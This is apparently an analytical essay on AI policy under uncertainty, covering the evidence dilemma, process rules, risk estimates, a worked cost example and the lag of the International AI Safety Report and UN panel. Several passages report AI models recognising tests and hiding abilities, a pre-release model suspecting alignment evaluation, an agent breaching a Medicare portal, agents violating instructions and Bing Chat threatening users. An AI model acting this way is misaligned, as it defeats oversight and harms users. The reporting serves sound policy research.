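The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the evidence dilemma to AI improving quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The first edition, a year earlier, warned only that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. The newer wording gives more weight to the case for waiting, because a harmful, entrenched rule keeps doing damage, while an unnecessary one wastes effort.

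The UN's scientific panel on AI leans toward acting early. In its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), the panel warns that evidence may arrive too late for the decisions that need it. In stating this dilemma, the panel doesn't mention the harm a bad rule could do. It calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable".

Time alone may not bring better evidence. The UN panel points out that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, or may recognise a test and hide what they can do. The safety report adds that developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Waiting therefore helps only if someone uses the time to design better tests or to get companies to disclose more.

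Several leading participants in this debate worked on the safety report, and they disagree about less than their slogans suggest. Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor were in its writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

### Demands for proof as a way to delay

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a very high standard of proof favours whoever profits from inaction. Their main precedent is tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Industries later used similar arguments about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

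Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat after it began threatening users in 2023, but never published a report on the cause. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory. A clean record can also be misleading, since the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before its tenth launch ended in disaster. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023.

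The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, at least for the newer AI risks. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reviewed the research and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for more proof of something well established. The evidence on AI and biological weapons is much thinner, and some of it conflicts.

The ozone layer is a closer match. Chemists predicted in 1974 that certain chemicals in spray cans would damage it, and the United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The officials who acted on that prediction were right, but people remember early warnings that came true better than those that didn't, and an official in 1978 could not have been sure whether this one would come true.

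### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because these rules are a way to get the missing information.

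They propose 15 goals, all of them process rules or institutions that apply whichever risk turns out to matter.

| Purpose | Goals |
| --- | --- |
| Give governments expertise | A public institute that studies AI risks and tests systems |
| Make developers keep records | Registration of the most advanced models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
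| Make the records count | Access for the public (with sensitive parts removed) and for regulators (in full); power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its peers |
| Open other sources | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine of the goals in full and five in part, while the United States had fully adopted only the first. California's SB 53 has since made several of them compulsory for the largest companies.

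The records have to be compulsory because companies have a reason not to keep them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer reports a possible design fault by email, an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. A company can avoid this risk by writing nothing down, but that is no longer the safer choice if every developer must write a risk assessment.

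Some of these rules would burden companies more than others. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", since the worst result is some extra paperwork for companies that the government didn't mean to cover. That is convincing for registration, but independent assessments require money, staff time and access to unreleased models, and opponents of SB 53 cared enough about its audits to get them removed. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do many of these things, but that is less reassuring for smaller developers.

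Another objection is that the records could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept this, but say it would happen only if the information persuaded people that more action was needed. Withholding information from the public to prevent regulation is hard to defend.

Other researchers reach similar proposals from different starting points. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate without yet imposing heavy rules. Governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers and write legal definitions that agencies can update quickly. Winter and Bullock reject strict precaution, partly because it is hard to know what to restrict when a risk is uncertain. But they think a competent regulator takes so long to build that governments must start before the danger is obvious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global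 AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, also calls for governments to set up reporting by the leading developers, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had.

None of this settles what to do about a dangerous model before the new evidence arrives.

### A higher bar for bigger commitments

In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that evidence of the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard. Casper and colleagues thought the article's four milestones were too vague to act on. The first milestone, for example, was a taxonomy of risks, and at least one such taxonomy already existed. They also objected that five of the authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

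Bommasani and a larger group published a fuller version in *Science* in July 2025, this time listing such ties. Narayanan was a co-author, as were all three leaders of the California expert group, which helps explain why the two documents are so similar. The *Science* group acknowledges that tobacco and oil companies exploited uncertainty to prevent action. It answers that evidence should guide policy and policy should speed up the production of evidence.

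Many of its proposals overlap with the 15 goals, including testing before release, more disclosure, and monitoring for harm afterwards. It also proposes legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to jailbreak a model to measure how easily criminals could misuse it. Jailbreaking violates most companies' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

The group differs more from Casper and colleagues in its emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. But marginal risk can take a very long time to establish. For biological weapons, even the large laboratory trial published in 2026 was too small to settle the question, so a government that had insisted on clear proof since the warnings of 2023 would still not have had an answer.

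The *Science* group proposes two ways to make the wait less dangerous. One is to strengthen defences that are useful with or without AI, such as software security. The other is to agree in advance which findings would trigger which responses. People can support such a plan even if they disagree about when, or whether, the evidence will arrive. However, someone would still have to decide whether a particular study was good enough to trigger a response, and AI policy has no settled way of doing that.

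### Can an estimate of risk justify a restriction?

People who want governments to restrict AI development often cite estimates of its existential risk, meaning the probability that it will lead to human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that these estimates have no sound basis.

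They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of a huge asteroid strike from physics and the frequency of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress. That leaves personal judgement, and judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. The upper quarter of AI experts and the lower quarter of forecasters differed by at least a factor of 100, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

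A good track record doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second forecaster overstates every very rare risk. With a standard scoring rule, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows roughly as

N ≈ 1/ε⁴

where ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give. When ε is 0.01, N is about a hundred million.

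Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to act legitimately, a democratic state must justify limiting people's freedom, and that "an expert feels that the risk is 10%" is a poor justification. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare events are useful and can inform policy. Hickman disclosed working for the forecasting site Metaculus. A reader commenting on the original essay raised a more awkward problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. The reader also asked whether a policy ought to do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

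A government that declines to act is also relying on an estimate, even if nobody writes it down. If a rule costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent, rejecting it makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 10%. The government only needs good reason to think the chance is above or below that threshold. The two medians from the tournament, 3% and 0.38%, are both below it. But if the rule costs a hundredth as much as the harm, the threshold is 1%, and only the 3% median supports the rule. Rough estimates are therefore enough for some decisions but not others. They can't guide any decision if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, because then any probability above zero justifies any measure.

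*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against waiting for experts to agree, since they may disagree until events settle the matter. It recommends investments that would be useful in many possible futures, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want.

### Emergency powers and ordinary defences

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) turned from probabilities to policy measures in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe three features that make a measure extraordinary: it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who would not cause them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

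The essay appeared in May, a few weeks before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign users off from its newest models. That order had at least two of the three features, since it burdened people who had done nothing wrong and came from a department acting alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would last and grow. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations removed those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals can match the leading AI models within months, so a restriction delays them only briefly unless the government keeps tightening it. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their systems.

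Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which the United States does badly. Building defences only after attackers have their tools is also a form of waiting. A few extra months can be valuable if defenders use them well, as the companies in Project Glasswing tried to do, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short-term restrictions might help. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, called on governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal, which Casper and Bommasani also support.

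### Who else would use a lower standard

Some people who take AI catastrophe very seriously still want strict standards of evidence. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many such people write, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but sympathises with their essay. The contributor argues that any standard that allows speculative claims about AI will allow other speculative claims too, and thinks looser norms are much more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation.

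The contributor compares waiting for vetted evidence to the practice of a court, which excludes rumours even though some are true. Waiting delays action. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, roughly 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. The contributor fears that policymakers will not have that much time with AI, and hopes that research can speed up.

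Policymakers may have to act before the evidence has been vetted, because some experiments stop being possible. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they did not want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

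Another contributor to the forum objected to the evidence dilemma because it treats acting without sufficient evidence as a respectable option. The contributor argued that if limited evidence is enough, creationists have limited evidence too. A commenter replied that a lot of evidence falls between pseudoscience and a well-replicated result, and that officials should give a promising early study some weight, though less than a confirmed one.

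The commenter's argument is stronger, since most preprints that later pass review keep their main conclusions. But a standard of "some weight" is easy to abuse. Democrats and Republicans in Congress already cite largely separate research, and each party would probably give too much weight to early studies that support its side. One safeguard is to require stronger evidence for measures that impose a heavier burden. A weak early study might justify asking a company for its test results, but not banning a vaccine.

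### A worked example

Whether to act or wait depends on a few quantities that people often leave vague. Suppose a risk has a 0.2 probability of being real and would cause harm worth 100, and a rule costing 10 would prevent it completely. Never acting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, while acting now costs 10 whether or not the risk is real.

The third option is to wait for a study and adopt the rule only if the study finds a risk. Its expected cost is

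W = p × [(1 − m)(fL + C) + mL]

where p is the probability that the risk is real, L is the harm, C is the cost of the rule, f is the share of the harm that people suffer before the study arrives, and m is the chance that the study misses a real risk. The first term inside the brackets covers a study that finds the risk, so that the government adopts the rule late. The second covers a study that misses it, so that people suffer all the harm.

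A perfect study never misses, so m is 0 and

W = 0.2 × (100f + 10) = 20f + 2

This is less than 10 if f is below 0.4, so waiting is better if less than 40% of the harm happens in the meantime.

Now suppose that the study tests an outdated model and misses a real risk 30% of the time. Then

W = 0.2 × [0.7 × (100f + 10) + 0.3 × 100] = 14f + 7.4

and waiting wins only if f is below about 0.19. The flaw in the study cuts the acceptable delay by more than half.

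If the harm would build up evenly over five years, an f of 0.4 corresponds to a wait of two years and an f of 0.19 to about 11 months. The median paper in Gabashvili's audit appeared 15.6 months after the release of the newest model it tested, so f is 0.26. The loss from waiting that long is 7.2 with a perfect study and 11.0 with the flawed one, so the flaw alone changes the right decision from waiting to acting.

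The median preprint took 218 days, which makes f about 0.12. Waiting for a preprint with the same 30% miss rate costs 9.1, slightly less than acting now. Because the preprint arrives sooner, in this example it could miss up to about 36% of real risks before acting now would cost less than waiting, compared with about 22% for the slower paper.

For a single sudden disaster, f is the chance that it happens before the study arrives. That chance may be very hard to estimate.

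### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that studies never raise false alarms, that the rule works and that its cost is fixed. The table changes one assumption at a time. The study's miss rate is zero in every row except the second.

| Assumption | Acting now costs | Waiting costs | Waiting wins if f is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 10 | 20f + 2 | 0.40 |
| The study misses 30% of real risks | 10 | 14f + 7.4 | 0.19 |
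| The study raises a false alarm in 20% of cases where there is no risk | 10 | 20f + 3.6 | 0.32 |
| The rule prevents only half of the remaining harm | 20 | 10f + 12 | 0.80 |
| The rule is hard to repeal, and costs 10 more if there is no risk | 18 | 20f + 2 | 0.80 |
| The government repeals the rule if the study finds no risk, so it costs only 4 in that case | 5.2 | 20f + 2 | 0.16 |

False alarms can push the decision either way. False alarms from the study make waiting less attractive, because the government may wait and then adopt a rule it doesn't need. With f at 0.35, the false alarms in the table raise the cost of waiting from 9 to 10.6, so acting now becomes cheaper. But the early warning may also be false. If officials took the original figure of 0.2 from something like the ransomware paper, and the true probability is 0.05, then never acting costs 5, compared with 10 for acting now.

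The case for waiting is stronger when a rule may fail. When f is 0.5, the original example favours acting, by 10 to 12. If the rule prevents only half of the harm, the same delay favours waiting, by 17 to 20. This is a realistic worry for AI. The UN panel found that existing governance measures rarely include checks on whether they work, and according to the safety report, evidence on risk management in practice is limited. Waiting would be even more useful if the study tested the rule as well as the risk.

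How easily the government can repeal a rule makes the largest difference. When f is 0.5, adopting a hard-to-repeal rule now leads to a loss of 18, compared with 12 for waiting. A rule that expires or that officials can quickly withdraw strengthens the case for acting now. When f is 0.3, the original example favours waiting, with a loss of 8 compared with 10 for acting now, but an easily repealed rule reduces the loss from acting now to 5.2. This advantage depends on the later study being right, since a study that missed a real risk would lead the government to repeal a rule it needed.

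The example can also represent the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. Take the flawed study that arrives after 15.6 months, and suppose that a disclosure rule costing 1 halves the wait and cuts the miss rate from 30% to 10%. The total expected cost is

1 + 0.2 × [0.9 × (13 + 10) + 0.1 × 100] ≈ 7.1

compared with 10 for acting now and 11.0 for waiting without the rule. The disclosure rule would still beat acting now if it cost as much as 3.8. The hard part is finding out how much faster or more accurate a real disclosure rule would make research. Nobody seems to have measured that, so the case for process rules has its own evidence gap, though a government can narrow it by adopting one and watching what happens.

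## Can official scientific assessments keep up?

Most governments lack both the specialists and the access to weigh evidence about AI themselves. Two international groups of scientists now do part of that work for them. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both summarise research published by others, so any delay in that research also delays their assessments, and the assessments add further delay.

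### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the safety report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with support from 28 countries and the EU. The UK AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a Quebec research institute founded by the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio.

More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and the writers then sent a combined draft to an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They also sent it to senior researchers, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers had full discretion over the text, so neither governments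 nor companies could insist on a change. The report does not recommend policies.

The writers cite preprints and company documents as well as reviewed papers. In the bibliography, an asterisk marks works that were published by a for-profit AI company or have more than half their authors at such companies. Of the first 100 references, 45 have one, partly because the opening chapter lists companies' products. The asterisk helps readers spot possible conflicts of interest, but works without one may have them too. The paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, has no asterisk, although nearly all its authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

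Relying on published work excludes some evidence. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) notes that the writers of the interim edition could not include classified or proprietary data. The UK institute may therefore learn something important from a confidential test while its staff help write a report in which they cannot mention it.

### Five publications in 21 months

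| Publication | Date | Time since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report, by 75 experts | May 2024 | |
| First full report, by 96 experts | 29 January 2025 | About 8 months |
| First Key Update, on capabilities and what they mean for risks | 15 October 2025 | 259 days |
| Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | 25 November 2025 | 41 days |
| Second full report, by more than 100 experts | 3 February 2026 | 70 days |

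The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was partly out of date before anyone outside the project could read it. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and 15 days later OpenAI announced early results for o3. In a note at the front of the report, Bengio (2025) told readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments. Bengio added that, until recently, he and many other experts had thought a breakthrough on one test of abstract reasoning was out of reach.

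The note kept the report current, but Bengio had to rely on figures that only OpenAI could have produced, so the report's newest evidence was also what outsiders had checked least. A chart in the note included o3's result on FrontierMath, which was more than twice the score that Epoch AI later measured for the version OpenAI released. Bengio did warn that there was no public information about o3's real-world abilities.

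Nine months later, the writers began issuing shorter updates. In the foreword to the first, published as part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain that AI is moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Important changes can happen within months or even weeks. The updates cover fewer subjects, so a smaller team can write them.

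No update to the 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. If so, readers have gone ten months without one, longer than they waited for the first update.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in 2025. The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

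The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. Mila expects the next annual report to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel also plans shorter thematic briefs on pressing subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether governance measures work.

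The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This rule makes it easier for 40 people to finish on time, but readers cannot tell how many of them support a particular finding. Like the safety report, the panel's report makes no policy recommendations. Mila says the panel wants to avoid having its work politicised.

The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so the report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. A defence ministry will find little in it about some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

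The United Nations panel lists seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy
- what AI will do to jobs, especially for people early in their careers
- how much AI helps private groups or individuals misuse chemistry and biology
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle
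- what effects the global supply chain has, from mining to the disposal of old hardware
- whether governance measures work in practice
- how AI affects people and societies over time

Faster publication would do little for most of these gaps. AI's long-term effect on civic life takes years to develop, so researchers can't measure it by posting preprints sooner. They have snapshots, such as case studies and product usage figures, but not the cumulative trend. For energy and water, the panel found no standard way of measuring and reporting use, so better figures depend on what companies and data centres disclose. Biological misuse is the only gap where research clearly has to keep up with new models, and there the slow part is the laboratory work.

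### How old the evidence gets

Two delays determine how old an assessment's evidence is when someone reads it. One is the time from the cut-off for evidence to publication, L. The other is the time between editions, T. Someone who opens the latest edition on a random day will find evidence with an average age of

L + T/2

counting from the cut-off, and the age just before the next edition is L + T.

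Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report came out about two months after their evidence cut-off. The first was published 55 days after the writers finished. The second covers evidence published before December 2025 and appeared 64 days after that cut-off. If a new edition comes out every 12 months, the latest edition's cut-off will be eight months old on average, and 14 months old just before the next edition appears.

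The table converts these ages into growth in the length of task AI can complete, using METR's November 2026 estimate that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

| Schedule | Average age | Growth in task length by then | Greatest age | Growth in task length by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly, two months to produce | 8 months | 4.7 times | 14 months | 15 times |
| Yearly, one month to produce | 7 months | 3.8 times | 13 months | 12 times |
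| Every six months, two months to produce | 5 months | 2.6 times | 8 months | 4.7 times |

Publishing twice as often helps much more than producing each edition twice as fast. That supports the decision to add Key Updates, as long as they continue. It also suggests that the writers should not skip outside review to save a few weeks.

These ages understate the problem because some of the evidence is already old at the cut-off. The UN panel wrote in July 2026 that, according to one study, the length of certain software tasks AI can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. METR first released that study in March 2025, more than 15 months earlier. The panel's reference list includes the version that NeurIPS published later.

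METR's newer figure of 3.6 months is just outside the panel's range of four to seven months. In a year, tasks would become 3.3 times as long at a doubling time of seven months, eight times as long at four months, and ten times as long at 3.6 months. A ministry that had planned for four months would have been nearly right, but one that had planned for seven would have underestimated a year's progress by a factor of three. METR published the new estimate four months after the report, so the panel can't be faulted for leaving it out, but officials who still quote the July range should know that there is a newer estimate.

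### Which statements lasted

The list of key developments near the front of the safety report states that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. That statement became outdated especially quickly. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is not directly comparable, because it describes tasks that a model completes only half the time.

METR's logistic curve can put the two figures on the same footing. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, the length of task that a model can complete reliably is

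t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

where h is the usual time horizon. With β set to 1, t is a quarter of h. For GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, that gives 34 minutes, which matches the report's half hour. For a horizon of 27 hours, it gives almost seven hours. The tasks changed in between and β may have changed too, so this is a rough comparison, but "about half an hour" was too low by something like a factor of ten within a year of the cut-off.

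Test scores also went out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in the first Key Update that, as of August 2025, the best models could answer about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, which probably explains part of the gain.

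The number of users went out of date less sharply. The 2026 safety report gives "at least 700 million" weekly users in one place and "almost a billion" people using AI in daily life in another. By July, the UN panel reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI. "At least 700 million" is still true as a minimum, but as an estimate in July it would have been at least 30% too low.

A warning about safety tests has held up much better. The safety report said that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment. The problem had become more serious, but the safety report's description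 of it was still accurate.

The safety report's statement about loss of control is harder to judge. It said that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left no clear path to regaining it. Four months later, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, and in July the UN panel described growing evidence of agents violating their instructions. Neither the breach nor the violations meet the report's definition, because people could still shut the systems down. But an official who remembers only that AI "lacks the capabilities" could easily worry too little about less extreme failures.

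Other statements last because almost nothing could contradict them. The writers thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same pace or accelerate dramatically. That was an honest account of expert opinion, but it will look correct in 2030 whatever happens, so it gives little help in choosing between policies.

These few examples fit Iacono's expectation that scores and statements about what AI cannot do go out of date first, but they are not a random sample. A proper test would check every dated claim in the report, and nobody seems to have done that. The report's writers could help by giving the date and model for each score, and by marking which findings they expect to change before the next edition.

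### Bodies that test models or raise alerts

Some official bodies avoid part of the delay by producing evidence themselves or by looking at one model at a time.

| Body | What it produces | Evidence it can use | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | A summary of research on the most capable AI and its emerging risks | Published work | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 |
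| UN panel | A summary of research on AI's benefits and risks outside military use | Mainly published work | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of individual models | Its own results, some from models that developers share before release | No fixed schedule |
| EU scientific panel | Advice to the European Commission and alerts about individual models | Published work and information that the Commission can demand from developers | When members see a reason |

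The UK institute's finding about Mythos 5.2 came out within weeks of the model's release. The safety report could not include it before early 2027, when a third edition would be due if the report stays on a yearly schedule. But the institute depends on developers for early access, and a test of one model cannot show how common a problem is across the industry or how it affects society. Judging the result also takes expertise. A summary that explains the combined results of ten such tests would probably serve a small country better, even if it arrives several months later.

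The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of up to 60 independent experts. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or meets the criteria for systemic risk, they can send the Commission a "qualified alert" explaining why. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. Neither the safety report's writers nor the UN panel has a similar power.

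An alert can be quick because the experts have to agree about only one model. They can also ask the Commission to obtain information that a developer has not published, which summaries of public research lack. But the Commission still decides whether to act, and its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026. It is too early to know how strong the evidence for an alert will have to be in practice.

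### One process or two

Pouget and colleagues anticipated many of these difficulties in August 2024, after a workshop that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment organised. They argued that no single process could do everything governments wanted. Involving more countries makes a report more legitimate but slower. Covering more subjects wins wider support but leaves more to disagree about. Insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

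Pouget and colleagues proposed two coordinated reports. The UN would lead a broad one over several years, and governments would help draft it. A separate group of independent scientists would publish the second at least once a year, on the risks of the most advanced systems. Pouget's team considered three possible hosts for the second report.

| Possible host | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
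| The network of national AI safety institutes | Technical knowledge and contact with developers | Few members, most of them wealthy |
| The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries | Long experience of yearly expert reports | China is unlikely to join as an equal |
| The International Science Council, which links scientific bodies | Global membership and distance from governments | Funding that often comes project by project |

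The UN report was modeled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each of the panel's main reports line by line, which makes it hard for those governments to dismiss the findings later. The whole process usually takes five to seven years. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of task that AI can complete would double almost 17 times in five years, so a report produced this way could not describe the AI models that were current when it came out. The process could still work for questions that change slowly, such as how to share AI's benefits between countries.

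The two reports that now exist are more alike than Pouget and colleagues wanted. The UN chose independent scientists and a yearly schedule, despite their warning that a purely scientist-led UN process might gain little political legitimacy. This made the process faster, and the members produced a report within about a year of the resolution. But governments did not negotiate the text, so they have less reason to feel bound by it. The safety report has yet to move from its British secretariat to a permanent international host.

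In 2025, Bommasani proposed instead that NeurIPS should lead efforts to form a scientific consensus on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in 2024, so it can bring together researchers who would never meet on a government panel. They would follow the climate panel's method of repeated debate and recorded dissent. Bommasani thinks the safety report should stick to summarising evidence and passing on any consensus this process reached.

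One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that they do not have to agree on everything, and that a clear record of where they differ would also be useful. That is a good answer for technical questions, such as whether a safeguard can be removed from an open-weight model. It is weaker for questions about jobs or democracy, where much of the expertise is in other fields.

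Industry influence is a bigger problem. AI companies provide much of NeurIPS's funding and employ many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for paper review could manage this. But a reviewer can step aside from one paper, whereas a consensus on regulation would affect every large AI company. Excluding all their staff would remove many of the people who know the newest systems best.

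The UN panel has since taken on part of the role, because its mandate is to document consensus and disagreement. But 40 people can't speak for a field of many thousands, so NeurIPS could still contribute by settling narrower technical questions, and the panel could cite its answers.

### Duplication and political support

Bommasani warns that parallel attempts at consensus may fragment opinion, whereas parallel research projects usually do no harm. Pouget and colleagues think two reports can support each other if their organisers coordinate. Whether a second report helps depends largely on its task. Two summaries of evidence can usefully cover different ground, but rival statements of what "scientists agree" would let governments pick the one they prefer.

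The 2026 safety report narrowed its scope to emerging risks from the most capable AI and dropped separate treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to limit overlap with the UN panel and complement its work. Still, at least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, have also worked on the safety report, and the UN report cites it. Shared members make coordination easier, but officials should not count agreement between the two reports as two independent confirmations.

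Other critics object to the content. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that the first safety report concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk, when a system's safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. The second edition is somewhat closer to this view. Its chapter on the subject, called "Technical approaches to risk management" in the first edition, is now called "Risk management" and includes sections on institutional problems and on society's ability to recover from harm.

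Governments object too. Ireland's representative on the interim report's advisory panel complained that the report's tone was "excessively negative", and the writers published the dissent. Publishing dissent is a better way to handle political pressure than softening the text until everyone accepts it. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the climate panel has made its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise.

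Independent writers cannot stop a government from leaving, however. The first safety report's advisory panel included a US Commerce Department official. The United States withdrew its support in 2026 and is missing, without explanation, from the second edition's list of nominating countries. Bommasani had already doubted the UN panel's future after President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025.

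The withdrawal has done limited damage to the science so far. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write the 2026 safety report, the leading American companies reviewed it, and two of the UN panel's members are American. The withdrawal probably does more damage to the assessments' influence. American companies make most of the leading models, and the US government can restrict or delay their release, as it did in June 2026. If US officials ignore both reports, the assessments will mainly inform countries that use these models but have little say over how companies build them.

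## What would make quick evidence more credible?

An official who has to decide next month cannot wait for the next yearly assessment. Medical researchers faced this problem long before people working on AI policy did. They developed rapid reviews, which shorten the work of combining studies, and living reviews, which a team keeps updating. The COVID-19 pandemic tested both, with mixed results.

### Rapid reviews

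A full systematic review takes an average of 67 weeks from registering the plan to publication, according to *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019). A rapid review takes between a few weeks and six months. *Rapid Reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit, 2026) describes the rapid review method that Cochrane's specialists recommend, and the table compares it with usual practice in a full review.

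| Step | Full review | Rapid review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Can be broad | Narrow, with at most seven main outcomes, agreed with the people who need the answer |
| Plan | Registered in advance | Ideally registered, with every shortcut listed |
| Search | Several databases, plus unpublished reports | At least two databases; other searches if time allows |
| Selection | Two people screen every record | Two people screen about a fifth; if they agree closely, one person does the rest |
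| Data | Two people extract them separately | One person extracts the essentials and another checks |
| Risk of bias | Two people judge each study | One person judges and another checks |
| Combining results | Statistical pooling where possible | At least a written summary |
| Certainty | A rating for each main outcome | The same, by one person, with a second person checking |

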